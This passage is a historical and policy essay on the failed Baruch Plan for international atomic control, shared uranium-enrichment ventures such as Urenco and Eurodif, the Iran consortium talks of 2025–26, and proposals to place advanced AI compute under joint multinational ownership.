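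If G were 10, L were 8 and A were 4, the Soviet government would have to be more than 67 percent sure that the Americans would finish. Fairer stages that reduced L to 4 would lower the threshold to 57 percent. If L stayed at 8 but the Soviet Union had no prospect of a bomb, so that A was 0, the threshold would be 44 percent. If A were 10 or more, joining would not be the better choice even with complete trust in the Americans.

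In November 1945 Vannevar Bush proposed three stages: an exchange of science, then inspection, and finally the conversion of American bombs to peaceful uses. The three-nation declaration that month called for separate stages, each building the confidence needed for the next. The State Department's version, drawn up in December, allowed a stage to begin before the previous one was complete. When Byrnes took a proposal to Moscow that month, he left out key passages on stages, which upset Truman, and Byrnes had to put them back.

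### Gromyko's reverse order

The Soviet proposal of 19 June 1946 called for the American concession first. Gromyko's *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) would have banned atomic weapons and required existing bombs to be destroyed within three months. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report of that week, says it also gave governments six months to pass laws against violations. Gromyko argued that the secret of atomic energy could not remain the property of one country, and the American consultants believed this too.

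Under Gromyko's proposal, governments would consider how to enforce the ban only after it had taken effect, according to OSTI's *International control*, a history by the US Department of Energy. He proposed a committee on sanctions and another on exchanging scientific information. Wu quotes the political scientist Joseph Nogee, who thought the proposal was "no plan at all", only a few principles and some suggestions for organising the Commission's work.

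The proposal gave the Americans the same commitment problem in reverse. They would have destroyed their bombs within three months, while nobody had the right to check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. They were also counting on the bomb to make up for their smaller army. The United States had demobilised quickly after the war, while the Soviet army still had about 175 divisions after its own reductions. An equal distribution of atomic plants would have left that difference in place, so American generals did not see it as the balance the consultants had in mind.

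Twelve days after Gromyko's speech, on 1 July, the United States exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It exploded another underwater on 25 July. The navy wanted to know whether ships could survive an atomic attack. The American government invited observers from the countries on the UNAEC, including the Soviet Union. The tests did not break any agreement, but they showed that the United States was still learning about a weapon it was offering to give up. *Pravda* wrote that they had undermined belief in American talk of disarmament. Gromyko told the Commission that month that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts".

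### The vote of December 1946

With the political talks stuck, the Commission turned to the technical question of whether effective control was possible, leaving aside whether governments would accept it. On 2 October its Scientific and Technical Committee reported that it found no basis in the available facts for supposing that control was technologically impossible. The Soviet representative called these conclusions "hypothetical and conditional", because most of the information came from the Americans and he considered it incomplete. The United States had released enough information to support its own plan, but a suspicious government would have needed more to check it.

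The Soviet government then changed its tactics, as the historian David Holloway shows in *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020) using cables from Stalin's personal archive. On 12 October Dmitri Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov and to Lavrentii Beria, who ran the Soviet bomb programme. He complained that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose all verification. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary.

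The next day Molotov proposed arms reductions and a ban on atomic weapons to the UN General Assembly. He condemned the Baruch Plan as a way to keep the American monopoly, and warned that the other side might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs of its own "and perhaps something else". When the Americans objected that he had said nothing about control, he asked Stalin's permission to add to his proposal permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, within the Security Council system. Stalin approved this on 9 November. On 14 December a committee of all the Assembly's members unanimously adopted a resolution on arms reduction that included most of Molotov's wording.

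The cables show that Stalin was willing to use the word "inspection", but not what he would have let inspectors see. Holloway writes that Stalin and Molotov's close attention to the talks does not mean they thought agreement possible or even desirable.

The Commission approved its first report on 30 December 1946 by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report followed the American proposals on most points, including the disputed question of the veto. It went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. Baruch and his staff resigned. According to the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), the report was on the Council's agenda by February. In March the Council sent the matter back to the Commission.

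### From amendments to impasse

In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed 12 amendments to the first report. Wu describes the disagreements of principle behind them, including whether to ban the bomb and set up controls in one treaty or several, in what order separate treaties should come, and whether the control agency could do research on atomic weapons. The disagreement over the order of the treaties repeated the dispute over stages, because a separate ban would take effect before the controls did.

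In June the Soviet government gave more detail about the periodic inspections it would accept. Inspectors would visit declared plants but could not be stationed in a country permanently. The American government said this amounted mainly to "bookkeeping and reports", and the Commission found that the Soviet proposals almost ignored secret plants. Periodic visits would also have reduced the warning time. If inspectors came every three months, a state could divert material the day after a visit and have almost three months before anyone checked.

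In its second report, in September 1947, the Commission went into much more detail and tried to answer the objection that the agency would be too powerful. The agency would own materials and plants only as a trustee for all the member states, and the treaty would limit what it could do with them. The report included 21 proposals on inspections, surveys and searches, some of which dealt with warrants. But the Commission was still refining international ownership, which Gromyko had called "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and feared would lead to interference in countries' internal affairs.

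In May 1948 the Commission reported an impasse and recommended suspending its work. The Soviet side wanted the work to continue. In the UN Security Council, the Ukrainian delegate, Manuilsky, said that suspending it would wreck the Assembly's resolutions on atomic disarmament. Soviet diplomats also complained that the Commission had had nearly two years to produce a convention banning atomic weapons, according to a record published by the United Nations. In June the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution endorsing the majority's plan.

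The General Assembly asked for further talks. That autumn the Soviet government proposed signing a ban and a control treaty together and putting both into effect at the same time. On paper, this removed the demand for an immediate American concession. The majority replied that a ban could take effect in a day, whereas a control agency would need years to survey the world's ore and take over its plants. Even if both treaties started on the same date, the Americans would have had to disarm long before the controls worked.

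The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. The talks stopped in November. The Soviet Union no longer needed an ADA to end the American monopoly, although it was still far behind the United States, which had more than 100 bombs. In November 1951 the United States, Britain and France proposed that states disclose their armed forces and weapons in stages and let others verify the disclosures. The Soviet Union rejected this as well. The General Assembly dissolved the UNAEC in January 1952 and gave its work to a new Disarmament Commission.

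### Was the offer sincere?

Historians disagree about why the negotiations failed. In terms of the calculation above, some blame low trust in the American promise, or terms that made it too dangerous to trust. Others think Stalin valued his own bomb so much that no terms would have persuaded him.

The evidence of sincerity is strongest for the people who wrote the original plan. Zaidi and Dafoe found every indication that they believed it could work. In 1948 Oppenheimer, quoted by Wu, still described the aim as breaking down international barriers through shared work. Truman was interested enough in early 1946 to have a proposal prepared and put to the UN, but he lost interest by the middle of the year after deciding that concessions would not stop aggressive Soviet policies. The same government could therefore have made a sincere plan in March and used it mainly for propaganda by the autumn.

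The historian Shane Maddock has argued that Baruch designed the plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". The terms partly support this reading, since they called for an early survey of Soviet resources and for penalties that no veto could block. Baruch and his advisers also made little effort to compromise. They preferred no agreement to a weaker one because they expected the United States to remain ahead for decades. When Gromyko made his counter-proposal, they did not want to reject it openly so soon, so they leaked to the press that the delegation could not accept it.

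None of this proves that Baruch wanted the Soviet government to refuse. His team seems to have believed that the plan was the most the United States could safely offer. Vanity explains some of his changes, since he had refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants' report. Several terms that the Soviet government found unacceptable, including international ownership and the early survey of ore, came from the consultants, whose sincerity is in little doubt.

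The case that Stalin would have refused any terms rests mainly on what he did. He began a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, before there was any American plan. The Soviet secret police had the Smyth Report, the official American account of the Manhattan Project, translated and printed in 30,000 copies. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb", and added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

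Gromyko's remark can support either side, because he linked Stalin's refusal to Truman's. A government that expected its rival to keep its bombs would build its own even if it preferred a world without them. A crash programme does not rule out a deal, since a state can build a bomb as insurance while it negotiates, and the Americans went on building bombs during the talks. The archives are therefore strong evidence that Stalin wanted a bomb in the circumstances he faced. Because the Americans never offered to stop production early, the archives are weaker evidence of how he would have responded to such an offer.

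There are other reasons to doubt that a fairer timetable would have been enough. Stalin opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet territory, whatever the order of the stages. Skobel'tsyn expected any international control organisation to be "in reality, probably… American", and the vote of ten to none in the UNAEC is unlikely to have changed his mind. Inspections might also have threatened a government that depended on keeping its society closed. The historian Vladislav Zubok speculated that if Stalin had died in autumn 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating towards the United States.

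### What Zaidi and Dafoe concluded

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the episode for lessons about controlling powerful technologies, including AI. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had enough separate causes that removing one would probably not have prevented it. They emphasise a conflict between transparency and security that better drafting could not have removed. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack or political unrest, and the Soviet government would have seen it as a threat to its existence.

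Zaidi and Dafoe were nevertheless struck by how far the idea got. The American government officially proposed an agency with more power over its members than the new UN Charter gave the United Nations, and nobody made comparable proposals for other weapons in the 1940s. They attribute this to the shock of the bomb, the recent war, the creation of other international institutions, and the prestige of the atomic scientists. They conclude that a sufficiently alarming technology can make governments consider schemes that would normally seem naive.

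But support for these schemes was fragile. Henry Stimson, the wartime Secretary of War, at first wanted the Soviet Union to liberalise in return for atomic information. By September 1945, just before he retired, he had dropped that condition and was urging a direct agreement with Moscow. Opinion turned against an agreement after newspapers reported a Soviet spy ring in February 1946. By 1947 even Oppenheimer was asking Baruch's successor, Frederick Osborn, to withdraw from the talks. Some officials had supported international control only because it was popular, or because they could blame the Soviet Union if it failed.

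Secrecy worsened the government's judgement. General Groves usually predicted the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he believed the United States and its allies could control nearly all the rich uranium ore. The effort to control the ore was secret, so few people could question his reasoning. Bush and Conant had estimated in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but Groves's view had more influence on Truman. Officials had much less reason to compromise if they expected the monopoly to last 20 years rather than four.

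Secrecy also hid how small the American arsenal was. In January 1946 military planners planned an attack on 17 Soviet cities that assumed a stock of 196 bombs, including a reserve, when the country had only a handful. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him the real number in 1947. American negotiators therefore did not know the size of the advantage they were protecting. Disclosing the number to the Soviet government might have made the American offer look less generous and the Soviet army look stronger.

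Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case, and that historians know much more about American decisions than Soviet ones. Their judgement that better policymaking would not have saved the plan is therefore hard to test. They suggest that agreement would have required very different conditions, such as a Soviet government content with a junior position, less conflict over Europe and Asia, or equality between the two countries in both atomic and conventional forces, which would have made it easier to find a bargain in which both gave up the same amount. The United States and the Soviet Union did agree to limit their nuclear forces in 1972, when their arsenals were much closer in size, but that agreement covered missiles and left the plants that made bomb material in national hands.

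## Nuclear plants that states have shared since 1970

No international body ever took over the world's plants for making bomb material. A few governments did share enrichment plants, mostly to save money or secure a supply of reactor fuel. Those plants are the closest thing to a trial of the 1946 design. They had joint owners and, in one case, several host countries, but unlike the plants proposed for the ADA, they operated alongside legal national plants.

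### Urenco

In March 1970, in the Dutch town of Almelo, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to enrich uranium together with gas centrifuges, and they founded the company Urenco to do it. Their motive was mainly commercial, according to the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), a report by experts from 26 states. Each country could have developed the centrifuge for its own power stations, but not at a competitive cost. An enrichment plant in Germany was also politically sensitive 25 years after the war, so the partners put the first German-owned capacity in the Netherlands, in a Dutch–German plant with an international staff. Germany later got a plant on its own soil, at Gronau.

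The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, and the German energy companies E.ON and RWE each own a sixth, according to Urenco's *Annual Report 2022*. The British, Dutch and German governments supervise the company through a Joint Committee with one representative each. Their treaty, published in the UK Government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), requires the committee to decide everything unanimously. The committee rules on safeguards and secrecy, on any transfer of centrifuge designs or equipment to other countries, and on the sites of major plants. The company must carry out its orders.

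Baruch wanted no government to be able to veto the punishment of a violator. In Urenco each government can veto any decision, which is normally a strength because one unwilling partner can stop an export or a new plant. But if a government seized a plant, the committee could not give the company any order without that government's vote.

The treaty also restricts its partners less than the 1946 plan would have. It bars them from exploiting the centrifuge commercially outside the partnership, but it does not bar Britain, which had nuclear weapons, from running its own military programme. The joint company may not make weapons-grade uranium for bombs, and no partner may help a state without nuclear weapons to get them. After the first ten years any partner can leave on one year's notice, though its promises and the safeguards stay in force until the governments agree on replacements.

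In the preamble, the three governments described joint enrichment as a contribution to European economic integration. Europe had already pooled industries that mattered in war. In 1950 Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed the European Coal and Steel Community as a way to make war between France and Germany materially impossible, since neither could arm without coal and steel. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded it by treaty the next year. The mines and mills kept their owners, but a joint High Authority could police prices, fine companies and, in a crisis, set production quotas, so a government would have found it hard to turn its steel industry to armaments unnoticed. No physical barrier stopped a member from breaking the rules and using the mills on its own soil. The long peace that followed had other causes too, including the American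 army in Germany. A recent proposal for AI compute takes the Community as its model.

### What holds a Urenco host back

Urenco's plants at Gronau, Almelo and Capenhurst in England had a combined capacity of 6 million separative work units a year in 2005. If each had a third of that, one plant could enrich enough natural uranium for a bomb in about a day. The time needed to make the material would therefore give the partners too little warning to protect them.

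The consultants of 1946 would have cited the other two plants as the safeguard against a seizure. If one of three equal hosts seized its plant and the other two responded by making bomb material, they would together catch up after twice the time they took to respond. Such a response is hard to picture here, because Britain already had bombs and the Dutch would have had to break their own promises in order to punish Germany for breaking its promise. The partners could have applied pressure more effectively through the alliance that protected all three countries and through the company itself.

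How much pressure the company could exert depended on who owned the plants, and the partners changed the ownership several times. At first they planned to own every plant in equal thirds, wherever it stood. A host that seized its plant would then have taken two thirds of it from its partners, and could have expected to lose its own third of the plants abroad. In the mid-1970s, when the partners disagreed about when to build, they moved to two-thirds national ownership, and later to 90 percent. At 90 percent, a host would have taken only a tenth of its plant from its partners and risked losing perhaps a twentieth of each plant abroad. The partners later put all the plants back under one owner with multinational management.

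The IAEA experts concluded that strong oversight of technology and staff, effective safeguards and an international division of expertise could make it "extremely difficult" for one partner to seize a plant. This is plausible, but no Urenco host has ever tried to seize one, and the German and Dutch governments had many reasons not to want a bomb. Urenco's record is therefore little evidence of whether the same arrangement would restrain a government that did want one.

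Urenco has since kept knowledge of how its centrifuges work within companies, separate from the countries that host the plants. It owns a plant at Eunice, New Mexico, under a 1992 agreement with the United States, which a later treaty text published by the UK Government keeps in force. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, calls this a black-box operation, in which the host has the plant on its soil but no part in its technology. France also adopted Urenco's centrifuges, which a joint venture between Urenco and the French company Areva develops and manufactures under a treaty published in the Dutch government's Tractatenblad (2005). A host without the technology could seize a working plant but would struggle to repair or extend it.

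These arrangements covered a small part of the world's enrichment. The experts put world capacity at about 50 million units a year, of which Urenco had about an eighth. Russia's national plants had about 20 million, two fifths of the total and far more than a strategic balance would have allowed any single country.

### What Khan took

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 for a Dutch engineering firm that did research for Urenco's Dutch partner. He had access to the plant at Almelo through his job, and his employer had him translate German papers on centrifuge design. At the end of 1975 he took what he had copied back to Pakistan and used it to build the country's enrichment programme. His network later passed the designs to Iran and Libya, according to the Washington Institute.

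No host had seized anything, and the plant kept working. Its uranium accounts could still balance to the gram, because copying a drawing removes nothing. Custody makes the loss of a plant visible, and good accounting can reveal missing uranium, but neither reveals that a design has been copied. The Almelo partners had foreseen the danger, and their treaty has an annex on security procedures and classification. Its rules covered information that the three governments shared deliberately, and did not protect against an employee who had a legitimate reason to read the papers.

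Joint ownership probably did not cause the leak by itself. A purely Dutch programme might well have hired the same engineering firm, and Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, which had one owner and far stricter security. But a partnership needs people in several countries to read one another's documents, which gives a thief more places to look.

The consultants of 1946 had counted on two barriers once knowledge spread, the ban on national plants and the ADA's control of uranium, but Khan faced neither. Pakistan had not joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and kept a right to peaceful nuclear technology. An enrichment plant in Pakistan broke no promise under it, and other governments had to argue about what the plant was for. Even with the designs, Pakistan needed roughly a decade to make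 material for a bomb, and it spent most of that time building the plant and learning to run it, as the consultants had predicted.

### Eurodif

Eurodif, a French-led company, had five member countries but only one plant, at Tricastin in southern France. The plant enriched uranium by the older method of pumping gas through porous barriers. Each member invested in proportion to the uranium it would receive, but only France knew how the barriers were made.

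Iran was one of the five. In 1974 Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi lent $1 billion to the French Atomic Energy Commission to build the plant, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. The loan would have entitled Iran to buy 10 percent of the plant's output, and in 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment. Iran held its stake through a Franco-Iranian company, Sofidif. An older report quoted in *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, a post by the Federation of American Scientists, says Sofidif owned 25 percent of Eurodif and Iran owned 40 percent of Sofidif, which would give Iran an indirect 10 percent share of Eurodif.

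The Iranian revolution deposed the Shah in 1979, the year the plant began operating. Sources agree that Iran never received any enriched uranium from the plant, but they differ on why. According to the Arms Control Association, the new government cancelled the agreement and stopped paying because Ayatollah Khomeini was not interested in nuclear power. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, writes that the Europeans reneged. The IAEA's experts describe a commercial problem in which Iran, like Italy, could no longer use the uranium it had agreed to take.

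The companies then claimed compensation and went to court to attach the repayments that France owed on the Shah's loan, in the case *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others*. A settlement was nearly ready by July 1991, when the Iranian foreign minister, Ali Akbar Velayati, came to Paris to finish it. French newspapers reported that he asked for enriched uranium at the last moment, and the French did not sign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. The two governments reached an agreement later that year. Iran kept its shares, but according to the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the 1991 terms give it no access to the technology and no right to take uranium.

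The accounts of 1979 can be partly reconciled. Iran seems to have abandoned the contracts first, and France later declined to let it back in. If so, France did not simply cheat a partner. The episode still showed how little control a shareholder can have over a plant abroad. France did not need to send in troops or expel anyone, because the plant was already on French soil and French engineers ran it. When the partners fell out, Iran had a claim for money but no way to obtain fuel.

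The IAEA's experts nevertheless praised Eurodif for enriching uranium only in France, which confined the risks of theft, secret programmes and seizure to one country. France was also a safe host in the narrow sense that it already had nuclear weapons, so seizing the plant would have added little to its power. But the arrangement that reassured other governments also left Iran dependent on France. Iran later insisted on enriching uranium at home, as the consultants of 1946 would have expected of a country in its position.

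### The IAEA's options

Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, appointed the expert group in June 2004, after newly exposed smuggling networks and the spread of enrichment technology had alarmed many governments. Bruno Pellaud, who had run the agency's inspections, chaired the group. It sorted possible arrangements by how much ownership they involved.

| Option | What it involves | What a customer or host could seize |
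|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed supply | Suppliers, a group of governments or the IAEA promise fuel to states that do without enrichment plants of their own | No enrichment plant in the customer's country |
| Conversion of a national plant | Other countries become co-owners of an existing plant | A plant that its own engineers already know how to run |
| A new joint plant | Partners choose the site, the staff and the technology together | A plant with only the equipment and knowledge that the partners allowed |

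The entries in the last column follow from the options. The experts themselves discussed seizure, which they called breakout. In their description, the host expels the multinational staff, withdraws from the NPT (which ends its inspection agreement with the IAEA), and runs the plant without international control. A party to the NPT can leave on three months' notice, whereas the ADA's host would have had no lawful way to end inspections.

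They proposed several measures against breakout. A multinational staff would let the partners watch one another and "may also constitute an obstacle" to a takeover. The founding agreement could require safeguards to continue after a breakout or after the partners dissolve the arrangement, and could extend them from uranium to essential components of the plant. It could also give partners full access to the technology, knowledge of assembly and maintenance, knowledge of operation only, or nothing. Less access makes a seized plant harder to run. If several countries hosted plants, scarce skills would also slow the other hosts' response to a seizure. A single joint plant has no other hosts, so its partners lose nothing by withholding the technology from the host country.

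If a host broke out anyway, the experts wanted its partners, the IAEA, NPT members and the UN Security Council to respond. They recommended that the agreement define violations, specify who would rule on them and list penalties that the partners could apply directly. They did not say what would stop the plant while these bodies deliberated, or how to get past a Security Council veto.

The experts also did not propose making joint plants compulsory. The NPT confirms its members' right to peaceful nuclear technology, and a rule that only joint plants could enrich uranium would change the treaty's bargain. The experts thought that states without nuclear weapons would accept such a rule only if it applied to everyone and the nuclear powers took further steps to disarm. Until then, new national plants would remain lawful.

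The market gave countries little reason to join a voluntary scheme. The experts mentioned a Finnish power station that in two years had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies. They expected capacity to exceed demand for another decade. Earlier schemes had failed for similar reasons and because of national pride. Countries that trusted the market did not need a joint plant, while a country that feared an embargo might want one but would prefer it on its own territory, where its partners would worry most about a seizure.

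### A shared plant in Iran

John Thomson, a retired British diplomat, and Geoffrey Forden, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed in *Iran as a Pioneer Case for Multilateral Nuclear Arrangements* (2006) that Iran and Western governments jointly own and run an enrichment plant on Iranian soil. Iran would promise not to enrich uranium anywhere else and accept extra inspections to check this. Western technicians would work in the plant around the clock, Western accountants would monitor the accounts, and Western managers would take part in every operating decision.

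Under those conditions a seizure could hardly go unnoticed, because Iran would have to remove the foreigners or stop them from working, and their governments would know within hours. But the plan left little warning time. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Forden and Thomson in JIR* (2006), it called for a plant at Natanz with a capacity of 5 million units a year, enough for about 40 large power reactors when Iran had none in operation. At full capacity such a plant could turn natural uranium into material for a bomb in less than half a day.

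Thomson and Forden therefore planned to make the centrifuges useless to a host that seized them. The plant would use Urenco centrifuges, and Iran would phase out its own older model, which descended from the designs that Khan had copied. In an article for The Forward, they explained that opaque barriers would enclose the sensitive parts of both models. Only Iranians would handle the Iranian centrifuges, and only Urenco's staff would handle Urenco's. Self-destruct mechanisms in the Urenco cascades would deter a seizure and disable the centrifuges if one happened. Arms Control Wonk describes a possible mechanism that uses the bearing under the rotor of one Urenco model. The bearing is so complex that few could make a replacement, and engineers might arrange for it to break if the rotor stopped.

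Such a mechanism needs no signal from abroad and no vote. On its own, though, it would mainly prevent Iran from dismantling the machines to copy or move them. Iran could still use them by keeping the rotors spinning, so the partners would also need a way to stop the cascades. A device that acts whenever a rotor stops might also wreck the plant in a power failure, at its owners' expense.

The arms control analyst Paul Ingram set out the two main objections to the plan when he introduced Thomson's *Open letter to the UK Government*. Iran might use the joint plant as cover for secret work, or it might seize the plant. The answer to both was that foreign staff would make such acts more difficult and that black-boxed machines would be hard to copy. Thomson and Forden added that Iran would be taking the property of powerful governments. These arguments rely on deterrence, and they assume that the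 Iranian government would care about good relations with the owners when it decided to seize the plant.

The two objections are more serious together. A secret Iranian plant with a capacity of only 5,000 units a year would need about 13 months to make material for one bomb from natural uranium. If Iran also seized a stock of ordinary reactor fuel at Natanz, the secret plant would need about three months, even if every Urenco centrifuge had destroyed itself. The self-destruct mechanisms would not stop Iran from using uranium already in store, so the partners would have had to ship the fuel abroad as fast as Natanz made it.

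Others objected to the precedent. Arms Control Wonk (2014) quotes a critic who thought winning the right to enrich after defying the Security Council was "hardly a model one would wish to see emulated". Another country might conclude it could get a modern enrichment plant by first building a bad one illegally. The same post says a joint plant would probably make little economic sense but might allow Iran to save face, which could matter more to its government.

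### The consortium talks of 2025 and 2026

The United States and Iran took up the idea in 2025, this time with Iran's Arab neighbours as partners. RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program* reports that the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, proposed a consortium of Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, perhaps with American involvement, at talks in Oman on 11 May. The American government denied that the talks had covered a joint venture, according to the Arms Control Association. Ynet's *Iran open to regional nuclear consortium, but will maintain own uranium enrichment* reports that Tehran later said the idea was not its own, but that it had responded positively. Tehran also said it would not give up enrichment at home under any circumstances.

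By the end of the month the Americans had adopted a version they credited to Oman. An American official said in Axios' *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer* (2025) that a regional consortium would enrich uranium for civilian use while the IAEA and the United States monitored it. Qatar and Turkey might also join. The offer left the plant's location unclear. In Axios' *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says* (2025), a senior Iranian official said that a consortium inside Iran might be worth considering, but that one outside was "certainly doomed to fail".

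Iran and the United States each had reason to fear the other's choice of site. A plant abroad would put Iran back in the position it had held in Eurodif, while Iran could take over a plant on its own soil. Omani and Saudi officials discussed building on an island in the Persian Gulf, so that Iran could say it was still enriching and the Americans could say it was not doing so on Iranian soil. Iranian negotiators planned to ask for one of Iran's own islands, possibly Kish or Qeshm, according to The Boston Globe's *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment*.

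The choice of island would have affected how other states could respond if Iran seized the plant. Iran could have taken over a plant on its own territory without giving others a clear claim of self-defence. Landing troops on an Omani or Saudi island would have been an armed attack on another state, which the UN Charter plainly allows that state and its allies to resist. Seizing a plant there would therefore have been the kind of clear violation that Baruch tried to write into his treaty.

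The 1946 consultants would probably have asked for several plants, one in each main partner country, so that no government had to depend on another. But then Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would also have had enrichment plants that they could seize, in a region where the United States wanted fewer such plants. The IAEA's experts had likewise noted that joint plants might spread the technology they were meant to contain.

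The Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 came before the two sides had settled the question, and a second war began on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire that June was supposed to lead to nuclear talks, but it collapsed, according to Israel National News' *Iran may resume nuclear negotiations*. In September Iran offered to dilute its most highly enriched uranium and then transfer it to a third party, according to sources cited in The National's *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (2026). Iran and the United States disagreed about who should act first, as the Soviet Union and the United States had in 1946. Iran wanted the United States to lift its blockade and release frozen money before Iran fully reopened the Strait of Hormuz, and the Americans wanted the strait open first.

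By November 2026 the consortium no longer seems to have been part of the negotiations. On 5 November Iran sent the US a new proposal through Qatar, but its details remained secret (Arab News, *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar*, 2026). Four days later, *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026) relayed an unconfirmed report by the Saudi channel Al Arabiya of terms under which Iran would enrich uranium to 3.67 percent on its own territory, dilute its 60 percent stock and readmit the IAEA's inspectors. The reported terms include no foreign owners or joint staff. Like the 2015 agreement, they are closer to the inspection that the consultants of 1946 rejected than to the ownership they proposed. On 20 November Araghchi was still describing keeping the enriched uranium inside Iran as one of his government's red lines (The Times of Israel, *Iran's FM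 sets red line on enriched uranium*, 2026).

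## Proposals to put AI compute under international or mutual control

Some proposals for AI compute would have several governments jointly own the data centres that train the most advanced models. Others would let companies and governments keep their chips while rival states checked how they used them. In the talks about Iran's centrifuges, negotiators repeatedly discussed a similar choice between foreign part-ownership of an enrichment plant and inspection of one that Iran owned. The AI proposals also differ on where the chips should be located and what other states could do if a host seized a data centre or expelled the inspectors.

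The researchers and advocates behind these proposals worry about different dangers. Some mainly fear that one country or company will use AI to dominate everyone else, so they want control of it to be shared. Others fear that nobody could control an AI far more capable than people, so they want to stop every country from building one until someone knows how to make it safe.

### Two ideas from 2023

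In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can. The consortium would have been the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and its member states would have banned such work everywhere else. Like the ADA, it would have combined international ownership with a monopoly, but it would have had a single laboratory instead of plants in several countries.

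The same year, Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and Turing Award winner, suggested a network of laboratories in several countries, so that if a government or a group of insiders captured one, the others could still work on defences against it. His reasoning is closer to that of the 1946 consultants, who also wanted to avoid depending on one site.

### An AI project modelled on Intelsat

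Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author describes as work in progress, sets out a more detailed design for joint ownership. The design is based on Intelsat, the organisation governments created in the 1960s to run communications satellites together, in which the United States at first held most of the shares.

The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries that the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later, but the author assumed that Washington would not accept it as a founder. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would be left out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps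 three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would agree not to train comparable models outside the project.

The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and votes, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 percent. Countries that followed the rules without joining would share 10 percent, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Forethought says this split would make the American government more willing to join, and that the United States has cheaper electricity than most of the other likely founders and could expand its supply more easily.

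This is a poor balance by the standard of 1946. In the simple siting model, a host with half of all capacity gains a lead that the others never eliminate, even if they all respond. Here the other half might be spread over eight countries. If governments holding only half of that share responded, they would have 25 percent of total capacity against the American 50 and would fall further behind every day.

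The project therefore relies on other protections. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to off-switches in the data centres. Engineers would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Forethought says both measures are there in case the United States takes full control of the data centres after the project has built AGI. If the encryption worked as intended, an American government that did this would still need at least five other founders to help decrypt the weights.

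The voting rules would help less. Under the draft treaty, enforcement is a major decision and needs two thirds of the votes. The other members together have 48 percent, so they could not pass a measure against the United States. Forethought's voting shares would therefore give the most powerful host a veto like the one Baruch tried to abolish in 1946.

An off-switch could bypass the veto, depending on who could use it. If each founder could use it alone, any of nine governments could stop the project, even over a dispute unrelated to AI. If six had to agree, the United States could not block a shutdown alone, but it could do so by persuading three of the other eight founders to wait, leaving at most five in favour.

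The other founders could also apply pressure by refusing to supply the machines and materials that the chip industry needs. Forethought lists this refusal among the threats that might persuade the United States to join. The other founders could still refuse after a seizure, but the pressure would work slowly. The seizing government would be unable to get new chips, but the ones it had taken would keep working.

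### A partnership without the superpowers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) also proposes shared data centres, but without the two leading AI countries, the United States and China. It is addressed to "bridge powers", its term for middle-sized countries with good researchers and some computing power. By its estimate, the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent.

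They argue that countries without advanced AI of their own must choose between two kinds of vulnerability. If they rely on American or Chinese models, a foreign government or company can copy their data, change the terms or cut them off. If they avoid those models, their economies and armed forces may fall behind. Few of them could afford to compete alone. The blueprint projects that the chips and equipment for the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025, and training a model costs a country the same whether it has five million users or five hundred million.

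The partners would pool computers on their own territory. Germany has Jupiter, a supercomputer with 24,000 AI chips, and France was due to get another, Alice Recoque, in 2026. The EU was planning five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. The partners could start by renting computers elsewhere, but Abecassis and colleagues want them to rely as little as possible on compute that is foreign-owned or located in non-member countries. Iran's experience with Eurodif illustrates their concern.

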